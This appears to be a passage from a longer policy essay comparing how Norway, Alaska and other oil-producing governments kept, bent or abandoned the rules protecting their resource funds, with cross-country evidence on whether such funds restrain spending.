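Norway now spends more than four times as many kroner from its oil fund as in the 2014 proposal, but a slightly smaller share of the fund. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Planned spending from the fund rose by almost a third after inflation between 2024 and 2026, partly because of support for Ukraine. The 2014 proposal equaled 5.5 percent of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas. *The Revised National Budget* (2026) put the 2026 figure at 12.6 percent. The fund was expected to pay for 26.8 percent of all budget spending in 2026, up from 21.5 percent in 2024.

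The 2027 budget shows how a percentage turns into money for particular groups. Jens Stoltenberg, who was prime minister when Norway adopted the guideline and is now finance minister, proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner of oil money, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). In November Labor agreed with other parties in the Storting to add 7.4 billion. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the deal's measures, which include cheaper diesel, lower kindergarten fees, a monthly transit pass for 499 kroner in every county and dental care for people over 75. The added money is about one three-thousandth of the fund, so the published share of the fund to be spent still rounds to 2.7 percent.

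### Why a guideline has been enough so far

No court enforces the guideline, so something else must explain its success. The simplest explanation is that governments have seldom had to give up much to follow it. Because the fund kept growing, a government that obeyed the guideline could still announce more oil spending than its predecessor, year after year. In the terms of the ten-party example, the winner had little to gain from breaking the promise because it could already spend so much while keeping it.

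The handover in 2013 is harder to explain that way. After losing the election, Labor presented a budget that left 54 billion kroner unspent that the guideline would have allowed, even though a defeated government has a reason to spend what it can before its opponents do. Norwegian parties take turns in power, and each can expect to inherit the fund again. Their situation is close to the repeated lottery, in which a winner pays because it will probably lose a later round. *The budgetary rule*, an encyclopedia entry, also describes broad cross-party support for the guideline, so a party that abandoned it could not count on another party's support.

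A breach would also be easy to notice. The government publishes one percentage with each budget, and journalists compare it with 3 percent the same morning. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules for this reason. The percentage is reliable because all withdrawals must go through the budget, so no ministry could spend the fund's money without changing it.

Norway also had other revenue, so it could wait to spend its oil money. The state expected to collect 1,560 billion kroner in taxes from the mainland economy in 2026, about three times its net cash flow from petroleum. Norway's history alone can't show which of these causes mattered most, and cross-country studies of resource funds are better suited to that question.

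The harder test would be a long fall in the fund's value. The 2027 budget implies a fund of about 22,500 billion kroner. If the fund lost a third of that, 3 percent of the remainder would be 450 billion, about 166 billion less than the state plans to use. The guideline allows governments to adjust over several years, but they would have to cut services or raise taxes each year, and voters have never had to accept large cuts because of the guideline. The IMF (2025) credits the guideline with preserving fairness between generations but warns that spending may now rise and fall with the markets. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports a debate in Norway about adding a separate rule on spending.

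The pressure may start even without a crash. In the commentary *Vi er feite, og slankekuren starter snart* (roughly, "We are fat, and the diet starts soon"), Skard (2026) cites a Finance Ministry calculation for 2028 to 2030, which shows that the government will need to find 8 billion kroner in savings or new revenue. That is a small sum for Norway, but having to find it would be a change from deciding how to divide an increase.

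### Alaska puts the principal out of reach

Alaska protected its oil money with a legal restriction. The best account of how it works is the state supreme court's opinion in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), which decided what the restriction covers.

The delegates who drafted Alaska's constitution in the 1950s forbade the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose. They called this "a fiscal evil" because they wanted each legislature and governor to reconsider every use of public money. A savings fund that later politicians could not spend would have violated the ban, so Alaska had to amend the constitution to create one.

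Governor Jay Hammond proposed the amendment in 1976, when the state expected oil money to "flood" in. He wanted to save part of the income for future generations and keep the government from wasting it. His version would have put 10 percent of mineral income, including production taxes, into the fund. The legislature raised the share to at least 25 percent but left production taxes out, so the deposits came mainly from royalties, lease payments and bonuses. Voters approved the amendment in a vote that "wasn't even close", according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026), a set of slides from an Alaskan policy forum.

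The amendment protects the fund's principal but not its income. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income, and spending any of it would require another constitutional amendment. The income goes into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Two House committee chairs wrote in a report that they wanted to give future legislatures "maximum flexibility" with the earnings, which might go back into the principal or out to residents as a dividend. Since 1982 the income has gone into a separate account, now the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend.

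In 1980 the legislature decided to pay residents a dividend that grew with the number of years they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this violated the guarantee of equal protection. The state then paid every eligible resident the same amount, $1,000, a round number that the legislators picked themselves. From 1983 onward the dividend followed a formula with three steps:

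1. Take 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years.
2. Transfer half of that from the earnings reserve to a separate dividend fund.
3. Divide the money by the number of eligible residents.

The first step caps the payment at what is available in the reserve. Averaging over five years smooths the payment, so one bad year in the markets doesn't wipe it out. The state followed the formula through 2015.

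### The 2016 veto and the court case

In May 2016 Alaska's legislature approved the usual transfer for payments to residents, an estimated $1.362 billion. In June, with the state facing severe budget shortfalls, Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the transfer to $695.65 million. Overriding him required three-fourths of the legislature, and when legislators met in July they did not vote on it. Each resident got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have given.

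The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called reducing the dividend "by far" his most difficult decision as governor and said he had done it so that Alaska could keep paying dividends at all. He had a serious argument, because the state had learned since writing the formula that its other income could collapse, and the alternative was to draw deeper on savings. But the dividend did not return to the formula when the fund recovered, and the reduction became permanent.

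State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to dedicate the fund's income to dividends in advance. If so, the formula moved the money automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

The court rejected this in August 2017. Winfree reasoned that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. Neither the legislators who wrote it nor the newspapers that explained it to voters had discussed a power to dedicate income, and he thought such a large change would have caused some debate. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

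The ruling revealed a weakness that had been there from the beginning. Attorneys general had raised doubts about automatic transfers in 1980 and 1983, and the legislature had passed an appropriation every year since 1982, apparently to be safe. Yet the supreme court itself had described the transfer as automatic in a 1994 case. Because the legislature always approved the full amount, Alaskans had little reason to notice that they relied on a yearly decision. A more firmly worded statute wouldn't have helped them, since the constitution forbids the legislature to bind its successors in this way.

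### Principal and payments after 2018

In 2018 Alaska lawmakers began using the fund's earnings to help balance the budget as well as to pay dividends, according to Fortune (2025). A law passed that year sets the yearly withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average market value over earlier years. The legislature decides how to divide the money between dividends and public services.

Alaska's 5 percent withdrawal rate is well above Norway's 3 percent, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the Norwegian estimate is for a different portfolio and Alaska's fund still receives royalties. Still, if Alaska's investments earn less than 5 percent a year above inflation over the long run, withdrawals at this rate will slowly reduce what the existing savings can buy.

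The fund was worth $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages it (APFC, 2026). The principal made up $73.8 billion of this, including $14.4 billion in gains on unsold investments. The earnings reserve held the other $18.1 billion: $4.0 billion already committed to the next yearly withdrawal, $10.6 billion available to spend, and $3.5 billion in gains on unsold investments. The $10.6 billion would cover between two and three more withdrawals if the fund earned nothing.

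The legislature can spend the reserve by a simple majority (APFC, 2025), so the 5 percent limit is also a promise that the legislature makes to itself. The Alaska Current (2023) describes a remedy that the fund's trustees first recommended more than 20 years earlier. Alaska would merge the reserve with the principal and take the percentage from the whole fund, so there would no longer be a separate reserve that politicians could legally empty. However, the principal would no longer be completely off limits, because a withdrawal after several bad years might reduce it.

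The principal is also less secure than the constitutional ban suggests, because the ban protects its dollar amount but not its purchasing power. State law provides for a yearly transfer from the reserve to offset inflation, but the legislature has to approve it. The legislature did not do so in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and the principal went without an estimated $1.5 billion. The mineral royalty deposits required by the constitution still went ahead that year, but they brought in $535 million, and the skipped transfer was nearly three times as large.

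| Promise | Where it is written | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska: leave the principal alone | Constitution | Kept since 1976 |
| Alaska: save at least 25% of certain mineral income | Constitution | $535 million of royalties deposited in fiscal 2026 |
| Alaska: protect the principal from inflation | Statute | No transfer in fiscal 2026 |
| Alaska: pay a dividend by formula | Statute | Followed from 1983 to 2015, then abandoned |
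| Alaska: withdraw 5% a year | Statute | In use since 2018 |
| Norway: spend the expected real return | Political guideline | Roughly kept since 2001, exceeded in the pandemic |

The table supports the case for constitutional protection, with exceptions. Norway's guideline has less legal force than Alaska's dividend formula but has lasted better. One difference is that Norway's guideline and Alaska's 5 percent law both give politicians money to spend, whereas the dividend formula took money they could have used for something else. Having lawful money to spend may also help explain why Alaska's principal survived, because legislators who can spend billions from the reserve have had little need to ask voters for the rest.

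A promise to share the gains from AI can fail in the same way. A company that gives shares to a foundation may be unable to take them back, but unless the terms also fix who receives the income and how much, the intended recipients' payments can still be cut, as Alaskans' dividends were in 2016.

### What the old formula would pay today

In 2025 the state paid each eligible resident $1,000, which by a rough calculation is far less than the formula would have given. APFC's *Understanding the Fund* gives the fund's realized income over five years as $25.0 billion. Under the formula, 21 percent of that is $5.25 billion, and half of this, about $2.6 billion, goes to residents. Divided among roughly 600,000 people, it comes to almost $4,400 each. Administrative and associated costs come out of the same money and the number of eligible residents varies, so the checks might have been closer to $4,000.

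The 2026 dividend was also $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs. The legislature set the amount in a bill, and nearly 600,000 people were due to receive it, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

The same calculation explains why many lawmakers consider the formula unaffordable. The fund provided $3.8 billion for dividends and services in fiscal 2026, and the full dividend of $2.6 billion would have used more than two-thirds of it. According to the Juneau Empire, a newspaper in the state capital, the fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations in an ordinary year, and the education and health departments cost $1.4 billion and $1.1 billion. The full dividend would have cost slightly more than both departments combined.

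### Do dividends create defenders?

Many people who favor dividends expect the recipients to protect the fund from raids, and proposals for an American AI dividend include the same idea. Alaska is the obvious place to test this, because it had paid out close to $32 billion by 2026. Someone who received every dividend would have collected about $54,000, according to Commonwealth North.

Alaska's record from 1983 to 2015 is the best evidence that a promise to share gains can last. Any legislature in that period could have approved less than the formula required, and any governor could have vetoed part of the dividend. None did, although the state could easily have found other uses for the money. Public expectations seem to have protected the dividend even though the law turned out not to.

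Those expectations did not save the formula in 2016, but they have probably kept the dividend from disappearing. The Juneau Empire reported in 2024 that the dividend's size had been a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016. Since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger payments in election years, evidently because they believe that claimants vote. The dividend was $1,702 in 2024, an election year, and $1,000 in 2025.

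It is less clear that claimants defend the fund itself, because paying larger dividends can shrink it. Before the 2022 election, Governor Mike Dunleavy and his allies suggested taking extra money from the earnings reserve to pay a larger dividend. The Alaska Current reports that the idea lost its urgency mainly because oil prices rose and paid for a larger dividend anyway. Dunleavy's proposed dividend for 2024, well above $3,000, would also have drawn down savings. It would have produced a deficit of roughly $1 billion, and spending at that rate would have emptied another of the state's savings accounts in less than three years.

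Claimants might still be decisive if somebody tried to spend the principal. That would require voters to approve a constitutional amendment, and people who receive a yearly check from the principal's earnings would have a good reason to vote no. This is plausible, but Alaska has never tested it, so it is unclear whether the dividend is why the principal has survived.

Critics say the dividend crowds out public services, and the figures support them at the level set by the old formula. Even at $1,000 per person, the dividend costs about $600 million, more than any state department except education and health. But Alaska could also raise taxes instead of choosing between dividends and services. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, objects that cutting the dividend to pay for government makes it harder for middle- and lower-income families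 to cover their bills. A cut of $3,000 per person takes the same amount from a cannery worker as from a surgeon, and few legislatures would propose a tax that did the same.

The evidence that dividends crowd out saving is more mixed. In fiscal 2026 Alaska's legislature paid for dividends and state services but not the $1.5 billion needed to protect the fund's principal from inflation. Canceling the dividend would have covered only about 40 percent of that amount, so the dividend cannot fully explain the shortfall. People who use state services also have a claim on the money, and they and dividend recipients vote now, while most of the people who would benefit from a larger principal in 2060 do not.

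Norway pays no dividend, and its savings have held up at least as well as Alaska's. Its citizens receive their share as hospitals, kindergartens and lower taxes, and they bargain over it within a total that the guideline sets in advance. Alaska's 5 percent law now sets a similar limit, but it came 36 years after the first dividend, when residents already expected a particular formula. More than a quarter of Norway's budget depends on the fund, so Norwegians have become a claimant group too. A fall in the fund's value has not yet forced them to accept a smaller share.

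## How were other resource funds emptied or bypassed?

Norway and Alaska kept most of the oil money they saved, but many other governments have not. Few broke the law to get at the money. Usually they changed the rule first or used a gap in it. The table lists seven ways governments did this and the written safeguards each country had against it. Ireland's fund was for public pensions and held no resource money, but what happened to it is a good test of what counts as an emergency.

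| Route | Case | Safeguard on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Repealing the rule | Chad, 2005 | A revenue law backed by World Bank loan terms |
| Raising the withdrawal limit | Guyana, 2021 and 2024 | A cap on yearly withdrawals |
| Stopping deposits | Alberta, 1987 | A fixed share of resource revenue |
| Withdrawing without a firm legal rule | Nigeria, since 2004 | Consent of three levels of government |
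| Changing the purpose in an emergency | Ireland, from 2009, and Russia, from 2022 | A ban on early withdrawals in Ireland, a budget rule in Russia |
| Overspending lawfully | Timor-Leste, from 2009 | An official estimate of sustainable income |
| Borrowing beside the fund | Ghana, from 2011 | A minimum share for saving |

### Chad pays off its enforcer

In the 1990s a group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to pump oil in southern Chad and send it through a 1,070-kilometer pipeline to the coast of Cameroon. ExxonMobil would go ahead only if the World Bank took part, according to the Global Greengrants Fund's *World Bank abandons oil pipeline Chad Cameroon* (2008). The Bank would take part only if Chad first passed a law on how to use the revenue.

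Chad's parliament approved a law on December 30, 1998, according to the World Bank's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*. It placed 10 percent of royalties and dividends in trust for future generations, and another 80 percent had to go to development projects, according to Down To Earth's *World Bank to assist Chad*. Unlike Norway and Alaska, Chad also had an outside enforcer, the World Bank. If Chad broke the agreement, the Bank could refuse new credit, stop paying out existing loans and demand early repayment, according to a Bank statement reprinted by Climate Diplomacy.

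Chad's oil money began to arrive in 2003, and President Idriss Déby soon challenged the terms, according to fDi Intelligence's *World Bank pulls out of Chad oil plan*. On December 29, 2005, parliament relaxed the law, abolishing the fund for future generations and letting the government spend more of the money on security. The government said it could not pay salaries and was fighting rebels based in Sudan. Eight days later, the World Bank suspended its lending and froze about $124 million in payments, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006).

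The freeze had some effect. Later in 2006 Chad promised to devote 70 percent of its oil revenue to reducing poverty. But the World Bank (2008) concluded that the government was still not spending enough on education, health and the other priorities it had agreed on with the Bank. On September 5, 2008, Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million of its pipeline loan early, and the Bank announced its exit four days later. Chad expected about $1.4 billion in oil revenue that year, according to Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008), so the repayment equaled roughly seventeen days of oil revenue.

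The freeze did bring Chad back to negotiations, so critics quoted in GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* were a little too harsh in saying that the Bank had never had any means of enforcing the agreement. But the Bank's penalties depended on how much Chad had borrowed, while Chad's temptation to break the agreement grew with its oil revenue, just as temptation grew with the prize in the ten-party example. The Bank had the most leverage before construction, when it could still have stopped the project by refusing to take part.

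### Guyana raises its limit twice

Guyana adopted its first fund law in January 2019, about a year before it produced any oil. The Parliament of Guyana's *Natural Resource Fund Act 2019* (2019) capped each year's withdrawal at the lower of two amounts. One was the most the finance minister thought the country could spend without making its other industries less competitive, after advice from a committee of economists. The other came from a formula:

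1. Estimate the year's oil revenue from a cautious production forecast and a seven-year average price.
2. Take 67 percent of it if production is below 200,000 barrels a day, 50 percent if it is between 200,000 and 400,000, and 33 percent if it is higher.
3. Work out a ceiling, which is either 25 percent of average non-oil revenue or 3 percent of the fund, whichever is larger.
4. Use the lower of the results from steps 2 and 3.

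The formula became stricter as production grew. Once 3 percent of the fund exceeded the result of step 2 in any year, the limit would permanently become 3 percent of the fund, much like Norway's guideline. A 22-member committee with no members of parliament would monitor compliance.

In Guyana, a new government took office in 2020 and replaced the law governing the country's Natural Resource Fund at the end of 2021. The National Assembly passed the bill on December 29 without debate, amid an uproar from the opposition, according to Stabroek News' *Revisiting the provisions of the Natural Resource Fund Act 2021* (2024). The president signed it the next day. The new law abolished the committee of economists, narrowed the role of the oversight committee and tied withdrawals to the previous year's deposits. The government could withdraw all of the first $500 million deposited, 75 percent of the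 second $500 million, 50 percent of the third, 25 percent of the fourth, 5 percent of the fifth, and 3 percent of anything more.

In February 2024 the assembly doubled each step to $1 billion and raised the percentages to 100, 95, 90, 85, 50 and 10. The table below shows the effect. Its first row is calculated backward from the $1.586 billion withdrawal that Guyana's Ministry of Finance announced in *Withdrawal from the Natural Resource Fund* (2024).

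| Year of withdrawal | Deposits the year before | Limit under the 2021 scale | Limit under the 2024 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.62 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.59 billion |
| 2025 | $2.57 billion | $1.28 billion | $2.46 billion |
| 2026 | $2.51 billion | $1.28 billion | $2.41 billion |
| 2027 | $6.50 billion (forecast) | $1.39 billion | $4.35 billion |

In 2025, Guyana's oil fund took in $2.51 billion and the government withdrew $2.46 billion, or 98 percent as much, according to Kaieteur News' *Guyana earned US$2.5B from oil in 2025, withdrew $2.4B* (2026). From the start of production to the end of 2025, the government withdrew about 65 percent of the $8.7 billion the country had earned from oil.

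The government gave reasons for both changes. The finance minister called the 2019 formula opaque and open to manipulation because a minister helped to determine the result, according to *New NRF Bill strengthens transparency and oversight*, from Guyana's Department of Public Information. The 2021 scale is a real improvement because anyone can apply it with a pocket calculator. But the 2024 scale is no simpler, so simplicity can't justify the second change. The ministry argued instead that larger withdrawals would give the country a better mix of oil money and debt, according to Guyana Times' *Increasing NRF withdrawals, debt ceilings exhibit sound fiscal management*. It also pointed out that the fund would keep 90 percent of any deposits above $5 billion a year, as Guyana Standard reported.

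The best argument for spending early is that Guyana needs roads, hospitals and power plants, which may be worth more to its people than foreign bonds. But it is hard to know whether the oil money pays for them. The law allows withdrawals only for national development priorities and disaster relief, but the government says it cannot trace the dollars once they enter the general budget. Stabroek News points out that the budget treats the withdrawals as ordinary current revenue. Without them, the planned surplus on day-to-day operations in 2024 would have been a deficit.

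The promise to save more in very good years faces its first test in 2026. The war with Iran raised oil prices, and Guyana's government expects deposits of about $6.5 billion this year, more than twice its original forecast. The fund received $1.26 billion in October alone, half as much as in all of 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Fund Takes Record US$1.26B Month* (2026). Under the 2024 scale, about a third of the year's deposits would stay in the fund. Kaieteur News' *‘Govt. must pay $170,000 extra cash grant to citizens’* (2026) reports that the accountant and lawyer Christopher Ram has already called for an extra payment of 170,000 Guyanese dollars, about $815, to every adult before the end of the year.

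The 2019 cap failed partly because only one side had agreed to it. Less than two weeks after losing a no-confidence vote, the governing coalition passed the law without the opposition present, and the opposition was in power when the money became large. Like the newcomers in Faillo and colleagues' experiment, the new government had no part in making the rule. The 2021 law had no cross-party support either, so a future government could treat it the same way. Every withdrawal since then has been lawful, and whether any was a raid depends on whether one judges it by the 2019 law or by its replacements.

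### Alberta stops paying in

A government can also leave its existing savings in place and stop adding to them. The Canadian province of Alberta created its Heritage Fund in 1976, the year Alaskans voted for theirs. The fund started with C$1.5 billion and was to receive 30 percent of the province's oil, gas and other nonrenewable resource revenue. In 1982, the province began moving the fund's investment income into the budget. It halved the fund's share of resource revenue in 1983 and suspended deposits in April 1987, when the fund held C$12.7 billion, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*.

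Oil prices had collapsed, and Alberta faced a large deficit. The deposits it canceled were worth an estimated C$216 million in the 1987–88 budget year, according to the Wikipedia article *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*. The fund's investment income brought the treasury far more: C$1.4 billion, almost a fifth of provincial revenue and more than the personal income tax.

Suspending deposits is sensible in a year like that, because borrowing money to put it in the fund makes a province no richer. But deposits did not resume for almost two decades and then lasted only two years, which the Fraser Institute criticizes in *Lax Heritage Fund rules allow governments to plunder Alberta's future*. Part of the delay is defensible too, since Alberta spent some of those years paying off its debt, which is another way to save. Still, the fund was worth C$12.2 billion in March 2005, less than in 1987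 even before adjusting for inflation. By then it had sent C$27.6 billion to the general budget, according to the Government of Alberta's official timeline, *Heritage Fund*.

Albertans still supported the fund, but most had other uses for the money that they put first. More than 50,000 people answered a government survey in 1995, and the government concluded that they wanted to keep the fund for future generations. In a survey in late 2002, 61 percent wanted it to remain primarily an endowment. But when a 1998 survey asked about priorities, saving more ranked behind paying off debt, cutting taxes and spending more on important services. Unlike Alaskans, Albertans were not due a yearly check from their fund, so no one received a smaller check when the deposits stopped.

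The province has recently relaunched the fund. Under a 2022–23 change in the law, investment income stays in the fund unless Treasury Board, a committee of the provincial cabinet, authorizes a withdrawal. The government has set up an arm's-length corporation to oversee the fund, which it wants to reach C$250 billion by 2050, according to the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Savings Trust Fund*. High oil prices have helped. In November, the Government of Alberta's *Q2 update* (2026) forecast a budget surplus of C$8.5 billion and a fund of more than C$36 billion by the end of the budget year.

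The relaunch did not bring back a fixed deposit rule. The C$2.8 billion deposit for 2025–26 came from cash left over from the year before, so a government with no spare cash can skip future deposits. Without further deposits, the fund would have to earn about 8.4 percent a year for 24 years and retain all of those earnings to reach its goal. The first time Alberta retained the fund's income, it did so for only about six years. Cabinet ministers could release the income again without asking the legislature to change the law.

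### Nigeria shares out an account with no legal basis

Nigeria opened its Excess Crude Account in 2004. Each federal budget assumes a price for oil and a level of production, and any oil revenue beyond that is supposed to go into the account. In an example from PLAC, a Nigerian policy organization, the 2022 budget assumed $62 a barrel when oil was selling for $100, so $38 a barrel should have been saved. Withdrawals required approval from the federal, state and local governments.

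The governments that could veto withdrawals from Nigeria's Excess Crude Account also shared the money withdrawn, so they all gained from approving them. In August 2010, state governors asked for the $4 billion then in the account, according to Nairametrics' *How Nigeria's Excess Crude Account got depleted* (2022). The president agreed to withdraw $3 billion, sharing $2 billion and putting $1 billion toward a sovereign wealth fund. A year later the governors went to the Supreme Court for that $1 billion, and it was eventually shared too.

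Governors who demanded the savings in the Excess Crude Account had a good legal argument that they were defending Nigeria's constitution. It requires the federal government to pay all the revenue it collects into one account, from which the three levels of government draw their shares. According to SweetCrude Reports, auditors found that deductions for the Excess Crude Account appeared to violate this clause, and one said the account had no legal authority at all. Alaska faced a similar obstacle in the 1970s and amended its constitution before it began to save.

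Between 2005 and 2015, $201.2 billion went into the account and $204.7 billion came out, according to *The Case for a robust oil savings fund for Nigeria* (2017), a paper by NEITI, the country's official transparency body for oil and mining. The account held around $20 billion at its peak, but only about $2 billion was left when oil prices began to fall in June 2014. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that it held $473,754.57 when President Bola Tinubu took office in 2023.

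Some of the withdrawals were defensible. According to NEITI, the 2008–09 price collapse was the only sharp fall that did not leave Nigeria with new debt and a shrinking economy, because that time the country had savings. An aide to Tinubu's predecessor, Muhammadu Buhari, said that $1 billion had gone to security equipment and that a substantial amount had moved to the sovereign wealth fund, where it was still saved. Outsiders could do little to check such explanations. The government disclosed almost none of the account's rules for deposits and withdrawals, according to a 2017 ranking described by Onwuemenyi (2017). The account tied for last place among the sovereign wealth funds assessed.

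Nigeria is now receiving another windfall. Daily Trust's *Nigeria* (2026) estimates that the war with Iran had brought the country about 5 trillion naira in extra oil income by October. The government has published no figure of its own, so Nigerians, unlike Norwegians, can't check whether their government is following its own rule.

### Emergencies in Ireland and Russia

Ireland created its National Pensions Reserve Fund in 2000 to help pay for public pensions as the population aged. The law required the state to contribute 1 percent of national income every year and prohibited withdrawals before 2025. In 2009, with the largest banks close to collapse, parliament changed the law so that the finance minister could direct the fund to invest in them. About €20.7 billion, most of the fund, went into Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland over the next two years. The state later turned what remained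 into a fund for investing in the Irish economy.

The government argued that it had few alternatives. It had guaranteed the banks' debts, and by late 2010 it could no longer borrow at an affordable rate. The European Union and the IMF lent it money on the condition that it contribute some of its own reserves. The fund also received shares in the banks, and the state has since recovered most of what it invested. In the meantime, future pensioners bore the risk, with no guarantee in 2009 that the shares would be worth anything.

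Russia's National Wealth Fund saves the oil and gas income earned from prices above a reference level, and the government may use it to cover a deficit when that income falls short. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, the government suspended its budget rule and drew heavily on the fund to cover deficits and support state companies. The fund's liquid assets shrank from more than 8 trillion rubles at the start of 2022 to less than 4 trillion at the start of 2025. Much of this was ordinary use in a narrow sense, because covering deficits had always been one of the fund's purposes.

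A withdrawal is an emergency measure rather than a raid if the people who wrote the fund's rules would have accepted the exception in advance. The same test separates a justified revision of a pledge from an excuse. Irish legislators in 2000 might well have agreed to spend pension savings to keep the state solvent, because a bankrupt state cannot pay pensions either. Chad's need to pay its soldiers might also pass, but it does not explain why the government abolished the fund for future generations instead of suspending payments into it. Russia's case is weaker because its government caused the emergency by starting a war, and accepting that excuse would let any government unlock its savings the same way.

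Guyana's 2019 law allowed emergency withdrawals only after a major natural disaster in the current year or the two before, and they could be no larger than that year's normal cap. These limits would have prevented most abuse. They would also have prevented Guyana from making an emergency withdrawal in a banking crisis, as Ireland did, though a government facing one would probably have changed the law.

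### Timor-Leste spends more than its own estimate

Timor-Leste, which became independent in 2002, set up its Petroleum Fund in 2005 under a law modeled partly on Norway's. Each year the government calculates an "estimated sustainable income" equal to 3 percent of the country's petroleum wealth, which is the fund's balance plus the present value of future oil and gas income. The government may withdraw more than this if it explains to parliament why doing so is in the country's long-term interest and parliament approves.

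Since 2009 the government has withdrawn more than the estimate in almost every year, and more than twice the estimate in several. It didn't have to repeal anything to do this, because the law requires an explanation but doesn't say what would make one inadequate. The parliamentary majority that judges the explanation also normally supports the government that wrote it.

Timor-Leste's explanation was reasonable at first. Much of the country had no electricity or paved roads, and a bond maturing in 2040 would do little for a child who needed a clinic now. Under this approach, which economists call front-loading, a poor country invests early, expects its economy to grow, and relies on taxes later. It works only if the investments pay off before the money runs out. Petroleum production has nearly ended, and the state still depends on the fund for most of its budget. A fund of $18 billion, roughly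 the size of Timor-Leste's in recent years, can pay out $540 million a year indefinitely if it earns 3 percent above inflation. If the government takes $1.2 billion a year instead, the fund will be empty in about twenty years.

### Ghana saves and borrows at the same time

Ghana's Petroleum Revenue Management Act of 2011 lets the budget use no more than 70 percent of expected petroleum revenue. The rest goes to a fund for years when oil income falls and to the Ghana Heritage Fund, which is for future generations. The Heritage Fund receives at least 30 percent of the saved portion, or 9 percent of the total. The government may not pledge either fund as security for loans.

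Ghana's Heritage Fund survived and grew, but the government also borrowed heavily, and the children for whom the fund was saving oil money will have to repay that debt. The government sold dollar bonds at interest rates of just over 8 percent in 2014 and 10.75 percent in 2015, while the fund held safe foreign bonds that paid far less. A country that borrows a dollar at 8 percent while keeping a dollar in a fund that earns 2 percent loses six cents a year. In December 2022 Ghana stopped paying most of its foreign debt.

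Some people defend saving oil money while borrowing. If Ghana had used the money to pay down its debt, later governments might have borrowed again and left nothing, whereas the Heritage Fund still exists. Borrowing can also be worthwhile if it pays for a port or a power station that earns more than the interest. But the safeguard in the 2011 law covered only the oil money. A separate law in 2018 capped the budget deficit at 5 percent of GDP, and the government suspended it in 2020, during the pandemic.

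## Which features made resource funds last?

Norway's parliament can spend its oil fund by a simple majority, and the fund has kept growing. Chad's government faced strict limits backed by World Bank loans but dropped them less than three years after its first oil revenue. Strict rules therefore don't explain why Norway's fund outlasted Chad's. Several economists who looked for a pattern in larger groups of countries have found that funds restrain governments less than their founders hoped.

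### What the cross-country studies found

A working fund should loosen the link between resource income and public spending, because the government saves in good years and draws on its savings in bad ones. An IMF team, Ossowski, Barnett and colleagues (2001), ran one of the early statistical tests of this. According to a later paper, *Fiscal Policy in Oil‐exporting Countries*, the team studied 11 oil exporters and Chile, a copper exporter, from 1965 to 1999 and found that funds had no significant effect on spending. The link was looser in some countries with funds, but Humphreys and Sandbu (2007) point out in *The Political Economy of Natural Resource Funds* that it had already been looser before those countries created their funds. *Stabilization and Savings Funds for Nonrenewable Resources*, the IMF team's study, also found that several governments had bypassed or changed their funds' rules.

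A larger IMF study, summarized in *Oil Boom Tests Producing Countries* (Ossowski, Villafuerte and colleagues, 2007), covered 31 countries that got at least 20 percent of their government revenue from oil in 2004. The price of oil rose from $18 a barrel in 1999 to $53 in 2005, and on average these governments used close to half of the extra revenue to spend more or to collect less from other sources. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that neither funds nor fiscal rules, which are standing numerical limits on things like spending or deficits, had a statistically significant effect on how governments responded to the boom (Ossowski, 2013, *Fiscal Rules and Resource Funds in Nonrenewable Resource Exporting Countries*). With about 30 countries, however, a test like this can easily miss a modest effect.

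*From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (Sugawara 2014) used more data and did find an effect. Among 68 resource-rich countries between 1988 and 2012, government spending was 13 percent less volatile in those with stabilization funds, which save money when resource prices are high and spend it when prices are low. Political institutions and fiscal rules also mattered. Later studies have not settled the disagreement.

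Humphreys and Sandbu's own test examined institutions rather than funds. Across 94 countries, they found no clear connection on average between yearly changes in oil revenue and in government consumption. They did find one when they accounted for checks and balances, such as a legislature independent of the president's party, using data on 91 countries. A doubling of oil sales went with a 9.2 percent rise in government consumption where checks were weak, but consumption hardly responded where they were strong. In their example, oil pays for 20 percent of a government's consumption, so a doubling of sales brings in new money equal to another 20 percent of consumption. If consumption rises by 9.2 percent, the government has spent 46 percent of the new money within a year.

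All of these studies measure how steadily governments spend, which is only loosely related to whether a promise survives. A government that spent all its savings in equal yearly amounts would still rate as steady.

A useful measure of compliance would have to count changes to the rules as well as breaches. Guyana and Norway both comply with their current rules, but Guyana raised its limit twice and saved almost none of its oil money in 2025. Ossowski lists Azerbaijan, Chad, Chile, Ecuador, Equatorial Guinea, Peru and Venezuela among the countries that relaxed, ignored, never applied or abolished fiscal rules during the boom of 2003 to 2008.

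### The selection problem

Countries with stable politics and competent administrations are more likely to design a fund carefully and to leave it alone afterward. Norway might well have saved its oil money without a fund. In a comparison of countries with and without funds, the effect of good institutions can therefore look like the effect of the fund. *Fiscal Policy in Oil‐exporting Countries* cites research which found that, between 2000 and 2009, a third of developing countries stopped spending more in booms and less in slumps. About half of them were oil exporters, and oil funds were multiplying in the same years, but the research identified better institutions as the main reason for the change.

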